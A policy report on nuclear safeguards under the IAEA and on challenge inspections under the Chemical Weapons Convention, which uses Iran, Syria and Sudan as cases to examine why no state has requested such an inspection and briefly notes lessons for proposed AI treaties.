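A simple seal is a wire loop closed by a capsule with unique markings, which inspectors compare with their records. Electronic seals continuously monitor a loop, often a fibre-optic cable, and log each time someone opens it. Both kinds make it hard to enter without leaving evidence, but neither stops a thief. A seal reveals entry only through the opening it closes, so inspectors also have to examine the rest of the container or room, including the walls.

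Cameras cover places that a plant can't keep sealed, such as the pond where a reactor's spent fuel cools. At reactors that refuel while running, unattended radiation detectors can count each fuel bundle as it leaves the core. Where spent fuel or other material is hard to measure again, the IAEA normally uses two surveillance or sealing measures together, so that inspectors don't have to remeasure it if one fails.

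People sometimes break seals by accident or in an emergency, and a broken seal alone doesn't show that any material is missing. The agency measures the material again to check.

If the state agrees, the equipment can send its data to the IAEA over a secure link. The agency authenticates the data to confirm that they come from the right device and haven't been altered, and encrypts them so that outsiders can't read them. Each device also sends regular signals about its condition, which reveal a dead battery or attempted tampering early enough for the agency to send someone. Remote transmission saves inspectors trips, but they still have to install the equipment, maintain it and investigate anything odd.

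These safeguards depend on knowing how the plant is built. An undeclared pipe that branched off before the measuring tank would let an operator remove plutonium that never entered the accounts. The state therefore tells the agency about the plant's layout, capacity and material flows, starting with preliminary information as soon as it decides to build. Inspectors compare the finished building with the drawings and return periodically to look for changes. The agency keeps the right to make these checks until it has confirmed that the plant is decommissioned, even if the plant has closed and no longer holds nuclear material.

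### Notice, access and surprise

INFCIRC/153 requires at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and at least a week's notice for most other plants. The IAEA may carry out some of these inspections without notice, choosing them at random. A state can object to individual inspectors, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the IAEA's Board of Governors may consider repeated refusals.

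The IAEA's model agreement also limits total inspection effort, measured in person-days of up to eight hours' access by one inspector. The limit for a reactor is 50 person-days a year. For a large plutonium plant, it is 30 times the square root of the plant's stock or annual throughput in kilograms, whichever is greater. A plant handling 900 kg can therefore receive up to 900 person-days a year, enough for three inspectors to be there most of the time, and one handling 3,600 kg can receive up to 1,800. The limit grows more slowly than the amount of plutonium, but it is still much more generous than the chemical treaty's fixed ceiling of 20 inspections a year for a country's lower-risk plants.

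Routine inspectors may visit only the "strategic points" that the state and the IAEA have agreed in advance, and may see the accounting and operating records. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that this system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared plants, but that outsiders discovered the weapons programmes involved, or governments abandoned them, before they produced a weapon.

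Predictable visits also let a state hide missing material by moving it between declared plants. Suppose two fuel factories in the same country each declare 100 drums of uranium, but the state has secretly removed ten from the second. If inspectors visit the first on Monday and the second on Thursday, the state can truck ten drums from the first to the second between visits, and inspectors will count 100 at each. Visiting both plants at once prevents this but takes more inspectors.

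Short-notice random inspections are a cheaper answer, which the agency developed for fuel factories. The operator regularly sends details of receipts, production and shipments, perhaps daily, to a secure electronic mailbox. Inspectors arrive on randomly chosen days, with little warning, and compare what they find with the operator's reports. The operator files each entry before knowing whether anyone will check it, so it cannot adjust the figures once inspectors are on their way.

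Inspectors who check few shipments can still be likely to catch a cheat who has to falsify many. If they have an independent 10% chance of checking each shipment and always recognise a false one when they check it, a cheat who falsifies one shipment has a 90% chance of escaping detection. That chance falls to 28% for a cheat who has to falsify 12.

Enrichment plants also need surprise inspections because centrifuges that make reactor fuel enriched to under 5% can be rearranged to produce uranium at much higher levels. The agency has a special right to enter the centrifuge halls at short notice, where inspectors look at the equipment, measure radiation and wipe surfaces for particles that would reveal higher enrichment. The rules limit what inspectors can learn about the centrifuges themselves because the technology is sensitive.

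### The annual workload

By June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, according to an IAEA document for its General Conference. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field that year. The agency also maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals, collected nearly 1,000 samples and acquired over 2,800 commercial satellite images.

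The IAEA reported slightly over 3,000 verifications at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations for the previous year. That is an average of more than two per location a year, compared with one visit every 25 years at the average chemical plant open to inspection. The nuclear figure slightly overstates the frequency of routine inspections, because the total also includes design checks and some visits that are not routine inspections. Frequency also varies widely between sites. A site with very little nuclear material can receive at most one routine inspection a year, while a large plutonium plant may have inspectors present almost continuously.

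Massimo Aparo, the head of the IAEA's safeguards department, said that inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023, Nuclear Engineering International reported. This is four times as many as OPCW inspectors spent in the field in 2024. The IAEA counts travel and rest in these days, so inspectors spent less time than this inside plants.

The amount of material under safeguards keeps growing, while the number of visits has stayed at about 3,000. In a leaflet, the IAEA acknowledges that funding has not kept pace with demand and says it must keep finding more efficient ways to work. It has coped partly by using cameras and remote data and by becoming more selective about where it sends inspectors.

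### Matching inspections to the state

Until the 1990s, the agency planned its inspections mainly plant by plant. Its Safeguards Criteria, developed between 1988 and 1995, fixed how often and how thoroughly to inspect each type of plant, according to the kind and amount of nuclear material there. In writing them, the agency assumed that any state might be able to turn diverted material into a weapon. Inspectors therefore gave a reactor in a country with no other nuclear industry much the same attention as an identical reactor next to a reprocessing plant.

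The IAEA now plans safeguards for each state as a whole. According to Bytchkov and Carlson (2024), this approach evolved from safeguards on declared material, through an "integrated" system that combined old and new powers. The agency first used the term "state-level concept" in its report for 2004 and began to customise its plans more systematically in 2011.

Planners first identify every technically plausible route by which the state could obtain one significant quantity in metal form. The state might, for example, take spent fuel from a declared reactor, secretly separate the plutonium at a declared laboratory, and turn it into metal at an undeclared site. Planners then decide which steps are most important to detect, set a target probability and time for detecting them, and choose inspections that meet those targets. The same spent fuel will probably need closer watching in a country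 with a laboratory that could reprocess it than in a country without one.

The planners also take six factors into account:

- the type of safeguards agreement and the agency's latest conclusion about the state
- the state's nuclear industry and technical capabilities
- the quality of its national accounting system
- whether particular methods, such as random inspections or remote data, will work there
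- how well the state cooperates, for example in sending reports on time
- the agency's past experience of inspecting there

The agency can make routine inspections lighter at some of a state's plants if it concludes that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, a finding it calls the broader conclusion. This conclusion requires the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access. According to an EU statement to the Board of Governors, the agency had drawn the conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 more. The EU supports the approach as a way to make safeguards more effective and efficient.

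In the early 2010s, Russia led a group of states that worried the approach would lead the agency to treat countries differently for political reasons, or to rely too much on intelligence from their rivals. The agency replied that the approach creates no new rights or obligations. Its glossary describes the six factors as objective, fact-based and exhaustive, and says the analysis of routes to a weapon involves no judgement about a state's intentions. The agency also says that the great majority of its information comes from states' own reports and its own verification work, though it also uses open sources and material from third parties.

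This answers part of the objection, because some of the factors are matters of fact, such as whether a country has a reprocessing plant and when its report arrived. The agency must still judge how much weight to give a late report relative to a strong accounting system, and two careful analysts could disagree without either being biased. The old plant-by-plant rules also involved judgement, but the agency made it once for all states, and a state could compare its treatment with a neighbour's. The state-level plans are internal documents. The agency consults each government about inspections on its territory, but a government that suspects unfair treatment cannot check how the agency weighed the same factors in other countries.

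## How a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention works

When one member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requests a challenge inspection of another, the OPCW must send a team unless a large majority of its Executive Council objects within hours. Article IX of the treaty, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, sets out the rights and duties. Part X of the Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets out the deadlines and distances. The full text of both is on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

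### Asking for an explanation first

A government that doubts another's compliance should, "whenever possible", first try to settle the doubt by asking about it, but it may skip this step and request an inspection at once. If it asks the other government directly, that government has ten days to reply with enough information to resolve the doubt. The questioning government can also ask through the Executive Council, which has 24 hours to pass the question on. The other government then has ten days to answer, and the Council has another 24 hours to deliver the answer.

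A government that finds the answer inadequate can take the matter further, though none of the following steps sends an inspector to the site. The Council may have the Director-General assemble a group of experts to examine the available information, and if that fails, the government can call for a special session of the Council. After 60 days without a resolution, or sooner if the matter is urgent, it can request a special session of the Conference, in which every member has a seat.

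In 2021 Britain, supported by 44 other countries, asked Russia directly about the 2020 poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny (Meier and Kelle, 2021). According to a British statement that the OPCW published, Britain and 12 other states again asked the Council in July 2024 to help clarify reports that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine.

A state can evidently meet the deadlines for answering questions without satisfying the states that asked them, as happened after Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain announced that the cause was epibatidine, a toxin, and on 5 March 2026 they put questions to Russia through the Council. The Director-General's office forwarded them the same day and Russia replied on 13 March, two days early, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of the Response by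 the Russian Federation* (2026). France wrote to the Council again on 4 May, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524 (Dated 4 May 2026)* (2026), which was 60 days after the request. In July Russia's ambassador, Vladimir Tarabrin, told the Council that Russia had given every clarification on time and that its critics wanted a confession, the Russian news agency RIA Novosti (2026) reported.

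### The request and the blocking vote

A request for a challenge inspection goes to the Executive Council and the Director-General at the same time. It must identify the state to be inspected and the proposed observer, and give the point of entry (usually an airport) and the size and type of the site. It must also describe the suspected breach and include "all appropriate information" behind the suspicion.

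The requesting state can withhold the exact location of the site until shortly before the Director-General has to pass it to the inspected state, which is 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country. The Director-General acknowledges the request within an hour and checks that it is complete, but doesn't judge whether the suspicion is well founded.

The Council has 12 hours after receiving the request to stop the inspection. It may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the scope of the Convention, and three quarters of all its members must agree. With 41 members, the sum is:

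41 × 0.75 = 30.75, so 31 votes

Since the threshold counts all members, a member that abstains or misses the meeting in effect helps the inspection to go ahead. If all 41 could vote, 11 of them could save the inspection by doing nothing. The requesting and inspected states may not take part. If both have seats on the Council, 39 members remain and 31 of them must vote to block, so nine are enough to save it. (One could argue for three quarters of the remaining 39, which is 30 votes, but "all its members" fits 31 better.)

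The Council normally needs a two-thirds majority of its members, or 28 votes, on matters of substance. If inspections needed approval under that rule, any 14 members could block one. *The CWC challenge inspection scheme*, an article in the *Michigan Journal of International Law*, lists this reversed vote among the procedure's notable features, along with the rule that a member state, not the OPCW, starts the process. The Secretariat prepares the mission while the Council deliberates, so a long debate doesn't give the inspected state more time.

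### From notice to the perimeter

The Director-General selects the team from inspectors whom the OPCW has approved for this work, excluding nationals of the two states involved. Most deadlines run from the team's arrival at the point of entry.

| Hours after arrival | What must have happened by then |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before arrival | The inspected state has received the request and the location |
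| 12 | The inspected state has begun recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 | It has accepted the requested perimeter or proposed another |
| 36 | The team has reached the perimeter |
| 108 | The team has access to the site |

The requesting state draws the perimeter of the area to be inspected, which must run at least ten metres outside any building and must not cut through existing security fences. The inspected state can propose a different perimeter, but it must enclose the whole requested area and should normally stay close to the requested boundary.

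Suppose the request covers one laboratory on a military base, and the host proposes the base's outer fence as the perimeter. The inspectors would have to wait farther from the laboratory, where they might not see a lorry move equipment to a warehouse on the same base. In exchange, they could claim access to everywhere inside the fence, including the warehouse, although they would have to negotiate how much of it they see.

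The two sides can bargain at the airport until hour 24. If they still disagree, the host must take the team to its proposed line by hour 36, and the talks can continue there for another 72 hours. If those also fail, the host's line becomes final. The latest time for access is the sum of these two periods:

36 + 72 = 108 hours, or four and a half days

Including the 12 hours' notice, a state can have five days between learning which site is under suspicion and letting inspectors in. An ordinary chemical plant gets the same five days before a routine inspection, but in a challenge inspection the inspectors spend at least the last three days waiting outside the site.

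The timetable is shorter for weapons sites, Schedule 1 facilities and declared Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 plants. If the declared boundary encloses the requested area, that boundary becomes the perimeter without negotiation. The team must reach the perimeter within 24 hours, and at most of these sites inspectors enter after a briefing and a discussion of their plan, which together last no more than three hours. Plants that make only unlisted chemicals don't qualify for this faster procedure, even though they include the small multipurpose plants that Bertha considers easier to convert to weapons production.

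### Watching the exits

Five days would be long enough to empty many buildings, so the negotiators added exit monitoring. By hour 12 the host must start recording every vehicle that leaves the requested area by land, air or water, using traffic logs, photographs or video, or else let inspectors do so. When the team reaches the perimeter, it takes over, filming the exits and keeping its own log. It may also go round the rest of the boundary under escort to check for other exits, and it can inspect departing vehicles. If the host restricts what inspectors see of a vehicle, it must make every reasonable effort to show them that the vehicle is unrelated to the suspected breach.

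For the first 24 hours after the state receives notice, nobody has to record anything. For up to another 24 hours, the only record may be the suspected state's own. The requesting government can partly make up for this with satellites, because it knows beforehand which site to watch and roughly when. A larger gap is that inspectors may not search people leaving the site or their private cars. Someone could therefore carry out a few grams of nerve agent in a coat pocket, though removing a tonne would require a lorry.

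While at the perimeter, the team can collect evidence in a band up to 50 metres wide outside it. Inspectors may take wipes and samples of air, soil and waste water, and point monitoring instruments inwards. If a plant has been leaking chemicals into a drain, they might find them before they go inside.

### Inside the site

The inspection may last up to 84 hours, or three and a half days, unless the host agrees to extend it. A team that gained access at the last possible moment and used all its time would finish about eight days after landing.

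Every member "shall permit" a challenge inspection, so refusing one would itself breach the treaty. The OPCW cannot force entry, though, and could only report the refusal to its members.

The state must also make "every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance", which requires more than letting inspectors in. It must allow "the greatest degree of access", subject to any constitutional limits on searches and to managed access, which lets it protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. If it keeps inspectors out of a room because the room contains missile parts, it must try to resolve their doubts another way, such as by letting them look in from the doorway. It may not use any of these protections to conceal a violation.

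An uncooperative host could still drag out the negotiations over each room until the 84 hours ran out. The treaty addresses this by requiring the final report to assess how much access and cooperation the inspectors received, and whether this was enough for them to do their job. If a host obstructs the team, that assessment may be the most informative part of the report. Other governments could draw their own conclusions from it, although it would not prove that the state has chemical weapons.

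The requesting state may send an observer, who can be its own national or a third country's. The host can refuse the observer, but the refusal goes into the final report. The observer may stay in touch with their embassy throughout, and the team must keep the observer informed of its findings. The observer can recommend where to look next, which may be useful if their government has intelligence it didn't want to put in writing, but the team doesn't have to take the advice. The host decides how much of the site the observer sees.

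### The reports and the penalty for abuse

The team submits a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to base, and the Director-General sends it to both states and the Council. Within 20 days of the end of the inspection, the inspected state receives a draft of the final report and can ask for confidential details unrelated to chemical weapons to be removed. The final report is due within 30 days of the end of the inspection and goes to every member state. The Secretariat keeps the most detailed findings in a protected appendix.

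The inspectors report facts and leave the Council to decide whether anyone broke the treaty, whether the request fell within the treaty's scope, and whether the requesting state abused its right to ask for an inspection. The requesting and inspected states can both take part in this review. If the Council finds a violation, it can recommend action to the Conference, which may suspend some of the violator's rights. The Conference can also refer grave cases to the UN. Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny* points out that only the Security Council, where Russia has a veto, can then impose binding measures.

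Members must "refrain from unfounded inspection requests", but the only penalty that Article IX names for abuse is financial. If the Council finds abuse, it must examine whether the requesting state should pay some of the cost, but it does not have to charge anything. A government whose sincere suspicion proves wrong has not necessarily abused its right. The cost of a week or two of inspection is unlikely to deter a rich country. The blocking vote and the embarrassment of a public finding probably protect better against frivolous requests.

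### What evidence survives five days

How much the delay matters depends mostly on the size of the operation. A factory that makes and fills chemical weapons by the tonne has reaction vessels, heavy ventilation, filling machines and stocks of raw materials. Removing them in two days, before inspectors reach the perimeter, would be difficult and would probably require many lorries, which a satellite could photograph. Much of the equipment has civilian uses, so inspectors would also want chemical traces. Nerve agents such as sarin break down in contact with water, but they leave behind distinctive compounds that last longer. These compounds can soak into seals, concrete and waste tanks, where hurried cleaning may miss them.

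The investigation of the sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, on 21 August 2013 is encouraging on this point. UN investigators reached the area five days after the attack. Uzumcu (2024), who was the OPCW's Director-General at the time of the attack, recalls that snipers had forced them back on their first attempt. They took samples from the surroundings and from people, and two laboratories separately confirmed sarin. But in Ghouta the sarin had spread over streets and into victims' bodies, which a government cannot clean as thoroughly as it might clean its own laboratory.

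Small-scale work is much easier to hide. Marc-Michael Blum, a former OPCW official, told Meduza that the epibatidine was probably made in an ordinary laboratory and that any traces could easily be gone before inspectors arrived. That seems right for an operation that needs only a bench and some glassware. The sampling rules can also hinder detection, because a host may limit the analysis of samples to chemicals on the three schedules and their breakdown products, and epibatidine is on none of the schedules. According to the UK government, the Director-General has confirmed that the Convention covers epibatidine, but inspectors might not be allowed to test for it.

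Documents and memories can outlast chemicals by years. In Syria, where a new government has cooperated with the OPCW since the fall of Bashar al-Assad, inspectors visited more than 20 locations in the year from March 2025. They collected over 6,000 documents but only 19 samples, and interviewed former weapons experts, according to Rev's transcript *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026). The host of a challenge inspection, by contrast, has been accused of non-compliance and could use the same five days to burn files and rehearse its staff's answers. Chemical analysis would not detect either.

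### Practice exercises and readiness

The OPCW has never run a real challenge inspection, so it practises with mock ones. According to the Thai Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2011), an exercise in Thailand in 2011 was the sixth field exercise, after earlier ones in Brazil, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands. Before 2007, nearly all of them took place at military installations. The OPCW (2007) noted that the Dutch exercise that year was only the second at an industrial site, after the one in Brazil in 1999.

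In the Thai exercise, Australia played the accusing country. It submitted its request in The Hague at ten o'clock one Thursday morning, without warning the headquarters staff, and 25 inspectors began work near Bangkok the following Monday. The inspectors didn't know the details of the scenario, and independent experts observed their performance. However, the OPCW (2011) said that the timing of the field portion had been known for some time, and Thailand had helped to write the scenario. An exercise like this can show whether inspectors know the procedure, but it shows much less about whether they could reach an unwilling country quickly.

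The OPCW has long worried about travel. In a 2003 paper for the members' first review of the treaty, it was still working out how to move large teams, heavy equipment and dangerous goods at short notice. Governments are supposed to arrange visas, airports, flight clearances and radio frequencies in advance, but many have not. The figures below are out of 193 members and come from the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) and its 2024 update.

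| Arrangement in place | States, May 2024 | States, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year visas issued or promised, or no visa needed | 147 | 144 |
| Point of entry named | 143 | 142 |
| Permanent clearance for non-scheduled flights | 22 | 51 |
| Radio frequencies provided or arranged | 84 | 86 |

Flight clearances improved sharply, but the other arrangements changed little. A request has to specify a point of entry, and 51 states had not named one. A state could also use a missing visa or flight clearance to delay an inspection without openly refusing anything.

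Training for challenge inspections has been uneven. The OPCW held no exercises for them or for investigations of alleged use in the year to May 2024, though it continued to train individual inspectors. In May 2025, 13 inspectors in Slovakia practised reconnaissance and sampling with live chemical agents, using scenarios based on both kinds of mission. The OPCW struggles to retain experience because inspectors can normally serve for only seven years. Members have let the Director-General rehire former inspectors, and the OPCW says this has led to a noticeable improvement.

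The OPCW declared itself ready to carry out a challenge inspection in July 2025, before the budget crisis. Part X lets a government ask the Director-General, before it submits a request, whether the Secretariat could act on it immediately. Operations are due to pause in December 2026 for lack of money, so a government considering a request that month would have good reason to ask.

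## Why no state has requested a challenge inspection

There is no public record of any state requesting a challenge inspection between April 1997, when the Convention took effect, and December 2026. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, found no request in the first five years. Greengarden's *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a law student's article of about 2020, still described the idea as "uncharted territory". A later request would have been hard to keep secret, because the whole Executive Council would have seen it and every member state would have received the final report.

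Governments have had plenty of suspicions about one another, and only they can act on them. Fernando Arias, then the Director-General of the OPCW, reminded the Council that the organisation's staff may not open an investigation themselves (*Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session*, 2025). To explain why no government has requested a challenge inspection, we therefore need to look at what governments decided when they believed another member was cheating. They might most easily have requested one over Iran, Syria or Sudan.

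### Iran

By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the Convention, and Iran had denied it. Tucker notes that the United States never requested a challenge inspection to settle the matter.

No state requested a challenge inspection even after a US speech in January 2002 made one seem possible for a while. John Bolton, the under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that challenge inspections "may in some cases be the most appropriate mechanism" for resolving doubts. He also said that some governments were wrong to portray the procedure as an abuse of political power.

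Tucker expected the timing and target of any first request to depend on politics, the need to protect intelligence sources, and fear that the accused state would demand an inspection in return. Any of these could explain American restraint over Iran, as could the simpler problem of not knowing where to send inspectors. Inspectors under Article IX go to a particular place, and a government may have good evidence of a weapons programme without knowing which building it is in.

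### Syria

Syria joined the Convention in September 2013, the month after the Ghouta attack, and declared a stockpile. Inspectors verified its destruction, but the declaration was incomplete. The Secretariat has raised 26 issues with the declaration since 2014. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), Syria had resolved seven by March 2026, and the other 19 involved large quantities of weapons and agents that Syria might never have declared. Chemical attacks continued. Greengarden cites a count of at least 336 during the civil war, about 98% of them attributed to President Bashar al-Assad's government.

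Members responded by creating special bodies for Syria outside Article IX. A Fact-Finding Mission investigates whether someone used a toxic chemical as a weapon, and a Declaration Assessment Team works to resolve gaps in what Syria declared. A joint body with the UN investigated who was responsible for chemical attacks until its mandate ended in November 2017. In 2018, members set up the Investigation and Identification Team to name perpetrators.

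That team's first report, in April 2020, found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had attacked the town of Al-Lataminah three times in March 2017, twice with sarin and once with chlorine. According to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, the Council then gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons involved, disclose any others and correct its original declaration. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021 the Conference suspended its right to vote and to hold office in the OPCW.

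These bodies could do work that a challenge inspection can't. A challenge inspection allows 84 hours at one site, which is far too little time to establish who ordered an air raid. The identification team spent nearly two years investigating a single 2016 attack at Kafr Zeita before concluding in January 2026 that a government helicopter had dropped at least one cylinder. But these bodies were less suited to finding hidden stocks while Assad's government was obstructing their work.

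The best-known argument for using Article IX concerns April 2018. On 7 April a chlorine attack on Douma killed about 43 people. A week later the United States, France and Britain fired more than 100 missiles at three sites they linked to chemical weapons. Paul Walker of the environmental organisation Green Cross International asked why the United States hadn't asked the OPCW to inspect the sites if it knew enough about them to bomb them. Greengarden argues that the United States should have requested an inspection and still could.

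One target of the strike was the Barzah research centre near Damascus. The Council had decided in November 2016 that inspectors should visit it twice a year, with unfettered access to every building. On their last two visits before the strike, they found no scheduled chemicals and nothing inconsistent with the Convention. Greengarden treats these results as a reason to doubt the choice of target, but also explains why they may have been weak evidence. Syria received notice of the first inspection on 19 January 2017, postponed it on security grounds, and let the team in on 25 February, 37 days later. Even then, inspectors did not see every area.

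If Syria had kept to the rules, a challenge inspection would have cut its warning from 37 days to about five at most. That would have helped inspectors find a production line, but it would have helped less with finding chlorine. A few lorries can move the cylinders in an afternoon, and a laboratory that makes medicines can plausibly explain having them. Syria could also have cited security again. The three governments wanted to punish one attack and discourage the next, which no inspection could have done by itself. However, Greengarden points out that missiles had a poor record too. Syrian aircraft were taking off from the Shayrat air base again within hours of the US strike on it in 2017.

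Inspectors have learned much more since Assad fell in December 2024 and the new government invited them in. More than 100 sites may have been involved in the old programme. Samples from two undeclared sites contained traces of nerve agent or related chemicals. On 15 June 2026 Syria added facilities, munitions and materials to its declaration, and on 9 July the Council restored its voting rights. The Council also approved a plan to destroy newly declared stock at Al Qutayfah, north of Damascus, including materials for making a nerve agent, according to Hiru News' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*.

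In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs in Syria, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports. It was the first such destruction there since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). Shatta's *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques* (2026) reports that Syria's state news agency announced the destruction of a first chemical missile in November.

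Evidence can disappear even when the host state is willing to be inspected. In August 2025, former weapons experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW and the Syrian authorities postponed a visit because the area was unsafe, and the OPCW asked the authorities to guard the cylinders in place. When inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Officials said the next day that someone had removed them on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. At the scrapyard, inspectors saw parts that might have come from gas cylinders. Syria opened an investigation.

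### Sudan

Sudan's army has been fighting the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces since April 2023. In 2025 the United States concluded that the army had used chemical weapons in 2024, and imposed sanctions. Sudan denied using them. In *Statement to the 109th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, the British official Lillie said that Chad, Mauritania, Benin and Guinea-Bissau had sent Sudan requests under Article IX, and that Sudan had responded. The requests were for clarification, not a challenge inspection. By October the United States and Sudan were also holding talks, which Britain welcomed in its *Statement to the 110th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*.

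In March 2026 Arias told the Council that the OPCW had received no "sufficiently substantiated request for additional activities" on Sudan. A government may still have made a less substantiated request for help. The phrase almost certainly does not refer to a challenge inspection, because the Director-General cannot reject a request for one on the grounds that the evidence is weak.

Much more evidence became public in September, when the Washington Post described documents, images and messages supplied by Middle Eastern security officials. The material pointed to a stockpile of 290 chemical munitions, shipments of chlorine diverted from civilian use, and two sites linked to making and testing the weapons. More than two dozen experts and officials the newspaper consulted found it credible, but cautioned that only access to the sites and witnesses could settle the matter, according to allAfrica's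 *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026).

Four days later, Euronews published a report by former OPCW officials, who had interviewed eight Sudanese witnesses in Nairobi. Two witnesses separately described a military aircraft over the Al-Jaili oil refinery in September 2024, barrel-like objects, and a strange smell. About 20 workers then had trouble breathing. The investigators considered the accounts credible and consistent but could not identify the chemical or prove it was a weapon. Two of the former officials said the OPCW and its members should investigate.

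Sudan has promised to cooperate while keeping control of the inquiry. In July the US State Department said Sudan's national committee could not replace an OPCW investigation. Sudan's foreign ministry rejected the remarks, according to allAfrica's *Sudan Rejects U.S. Remarks On Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sudan Opens Door to Int'l Probe into Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026) reports that the government also said it was ready to work with the OPCW and had never meant the committee as a substitute. In October African rights groups called on Sudan to open its sites to inspectors, according to The National's *African NGO forum urges Sudan to open sites to chemical weapons inspectors* (2026).

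The Russian state news agency Sputnik reported in Chinese that Dallafior, the new Director-General, said on 23 November that the OPCW had offered Sudan technical help to investigate the reported stockpile, and asked any government with relevant information to share it. allAfrica's *Sudan Participates in 31st Conference of States Parties to Chemical Weapons Convention* (2026) reports that Sudan told the same conference its national committee had begun checking the allegations. In that account, Sudan did not say whether it would accept the offer.

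### Why accusers hold back

A government has to reveal some of what it knows to make a request, which can endanger its sources. In a fictional case used by Tucker's workshop, the United States suspects a chemical complex because of infrared images of unusual night work, an intercepted telephone call between two managers, and a doctor who once met a worker from the plant. The United States could describe the images fairly safely. But if it quoted the call, the managers would stop using that telephone, and if it mentioned the worker, the regime could go looking for that person. Even if the request only named the complex, the accused state would learn where it had a leak.

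This reason could easily have applied to Iran. It applied less to Syria in 2018, because the three governments revealed which sites they suspected when they bombed them, though they still didn't have to explain how they knew. In Sudan, newspapers have already published the suspicions, so the army has had months to move any stockpile that was at the two sites in September 2026.

An inspection that finds nothing could also leave the accuser worse off. Tucker thought inspectors unlikely to find filled munitions and more likely to find a pattern of discrepancies, which is harder to explain to the public. Suppose a government is 80% sure that a site hides chemical weapons, and that inspectors arriving after five days' warning would find proof half the time if the weapons were there. The chance that they find nothing is:

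(0.8 × 0.5) + 0.2 = 0.6

So even a well-founded request would find no violation six times in ten. The accuser should then still put the chance of a violation at about 67% (0.4 ÷ 0.6), but the accused state could show the world a clean report. Barzah is a small example, since critics of the 2018 strikes cited the site's clean inspections against the governments that bombed it.

Every government also has a reason to let another make the first request. Tucker expected that request to set the tone for all later ones, and warned that a badly run inspection could damage the credibility of the Convention.

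The United States could plausibly worry about retaliation, because it has a large chemical industry and many military sites that could be inspected in return. Cuba had already accused it of breaking the Convention at its naval base at Guantanamo Bay. Fear of retaliation could also explain why no state requested an inspection of Iran, or of Syria, whose ally Russia could have retaliated. It explains much less about Sudan. Benin and Guinea-Bissau would probably have lost little if Sudan had demanded an inspection in return, yet they asked only for clarification.

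Powerful allies cannot easily stop an inspection, because 31 Council members have to vote against it, but they can protect the guilty state afterwards. Russia and Iran backed Assad, and Russia could veto binding measures in the Security Council, so the three governments might have won their case in 2018 and gained little from it. But Syria lost its voting rights in 2021 despite Russian support. Allies therefore discourage requests by reducing what an accuser can expect to gain, but they do not explain why no state has made one.

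The explanation that states had easier alternatives fits all three cases better. A government can impose sanctions on its own authority, when it chooses, and without showing its evidence to a foreign inspector. Britain sanctioned senior members of Russia's chemical defence troops in July 2025 because of Russian chemical attacks in Ukraine. A clarification request takes little more than a letter. In Syria, the special bodies gave members a way to investigate without any of them having to make the first request for a challenge inspection.

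Technical visits are another alternative, but the OPCW needs an invitation to make one. At Ukraine's request, it has made three such visits and confirmed CS, a riot control agent, in samples from the battlefield, where the Convention forbids its use. Russia asked for a visit in July 2025, and the OPCW was still discussing the terms with it in March 2026. These visits suit a state that says it is the victim. When the state under suspicion controls the site, as in Sudan, it can decline the offer or delay its answer. A challenge inspection is the only one of these tools that obliges an unwilling state to let inspectors in, but it is also the most politically damaging for the accuser.

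Stronger inspection rights in a new treaty would not help much if governments still found other options easier than requesting an inspection. For this reason, some proposals for AI would have certain evidence trigger an inspection automatically.

### A deterrent or an empty threat

The absence of requests may be a sign that challenge inspections are working as a deterrent. Bolton called them a deterrent as well as a way to establish facts, and the treaty's negotiators intended them to be both. On this view, a government considering a secret weapons plant doesn't build it because a rival might learn of it and send inspectors within days. The same possibility could persuade a government under suspicion to answer questions or invite inspectors, because a voluntary visit is less humiliating than a challenge inspection.

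In 2002, Tucker reported that some officials and analysts feared the challenge inspection provisions would "lose all political credibility" unless a state used them soon. No state has used them in the 24 years since. A state considering cheating weighs the chance that another state will request an inspection, the chance that inspectors will then find proof, and the penalty that would follow. If the chance of a request is close to zero, the other two do little to deter cheating.

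The lack of requests so far doesn't prove on its own that the chance of one is zero. If requests came at random, once every ten years on average, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none between April 1997 and December 2026. In practice, a request depends on a state that strongly suspects another and has a reason to act. In the cases of Iran, Syria and Sudan, such states existed but did something else. A cheating state would learn more from those decisions than from the number of years without a request.

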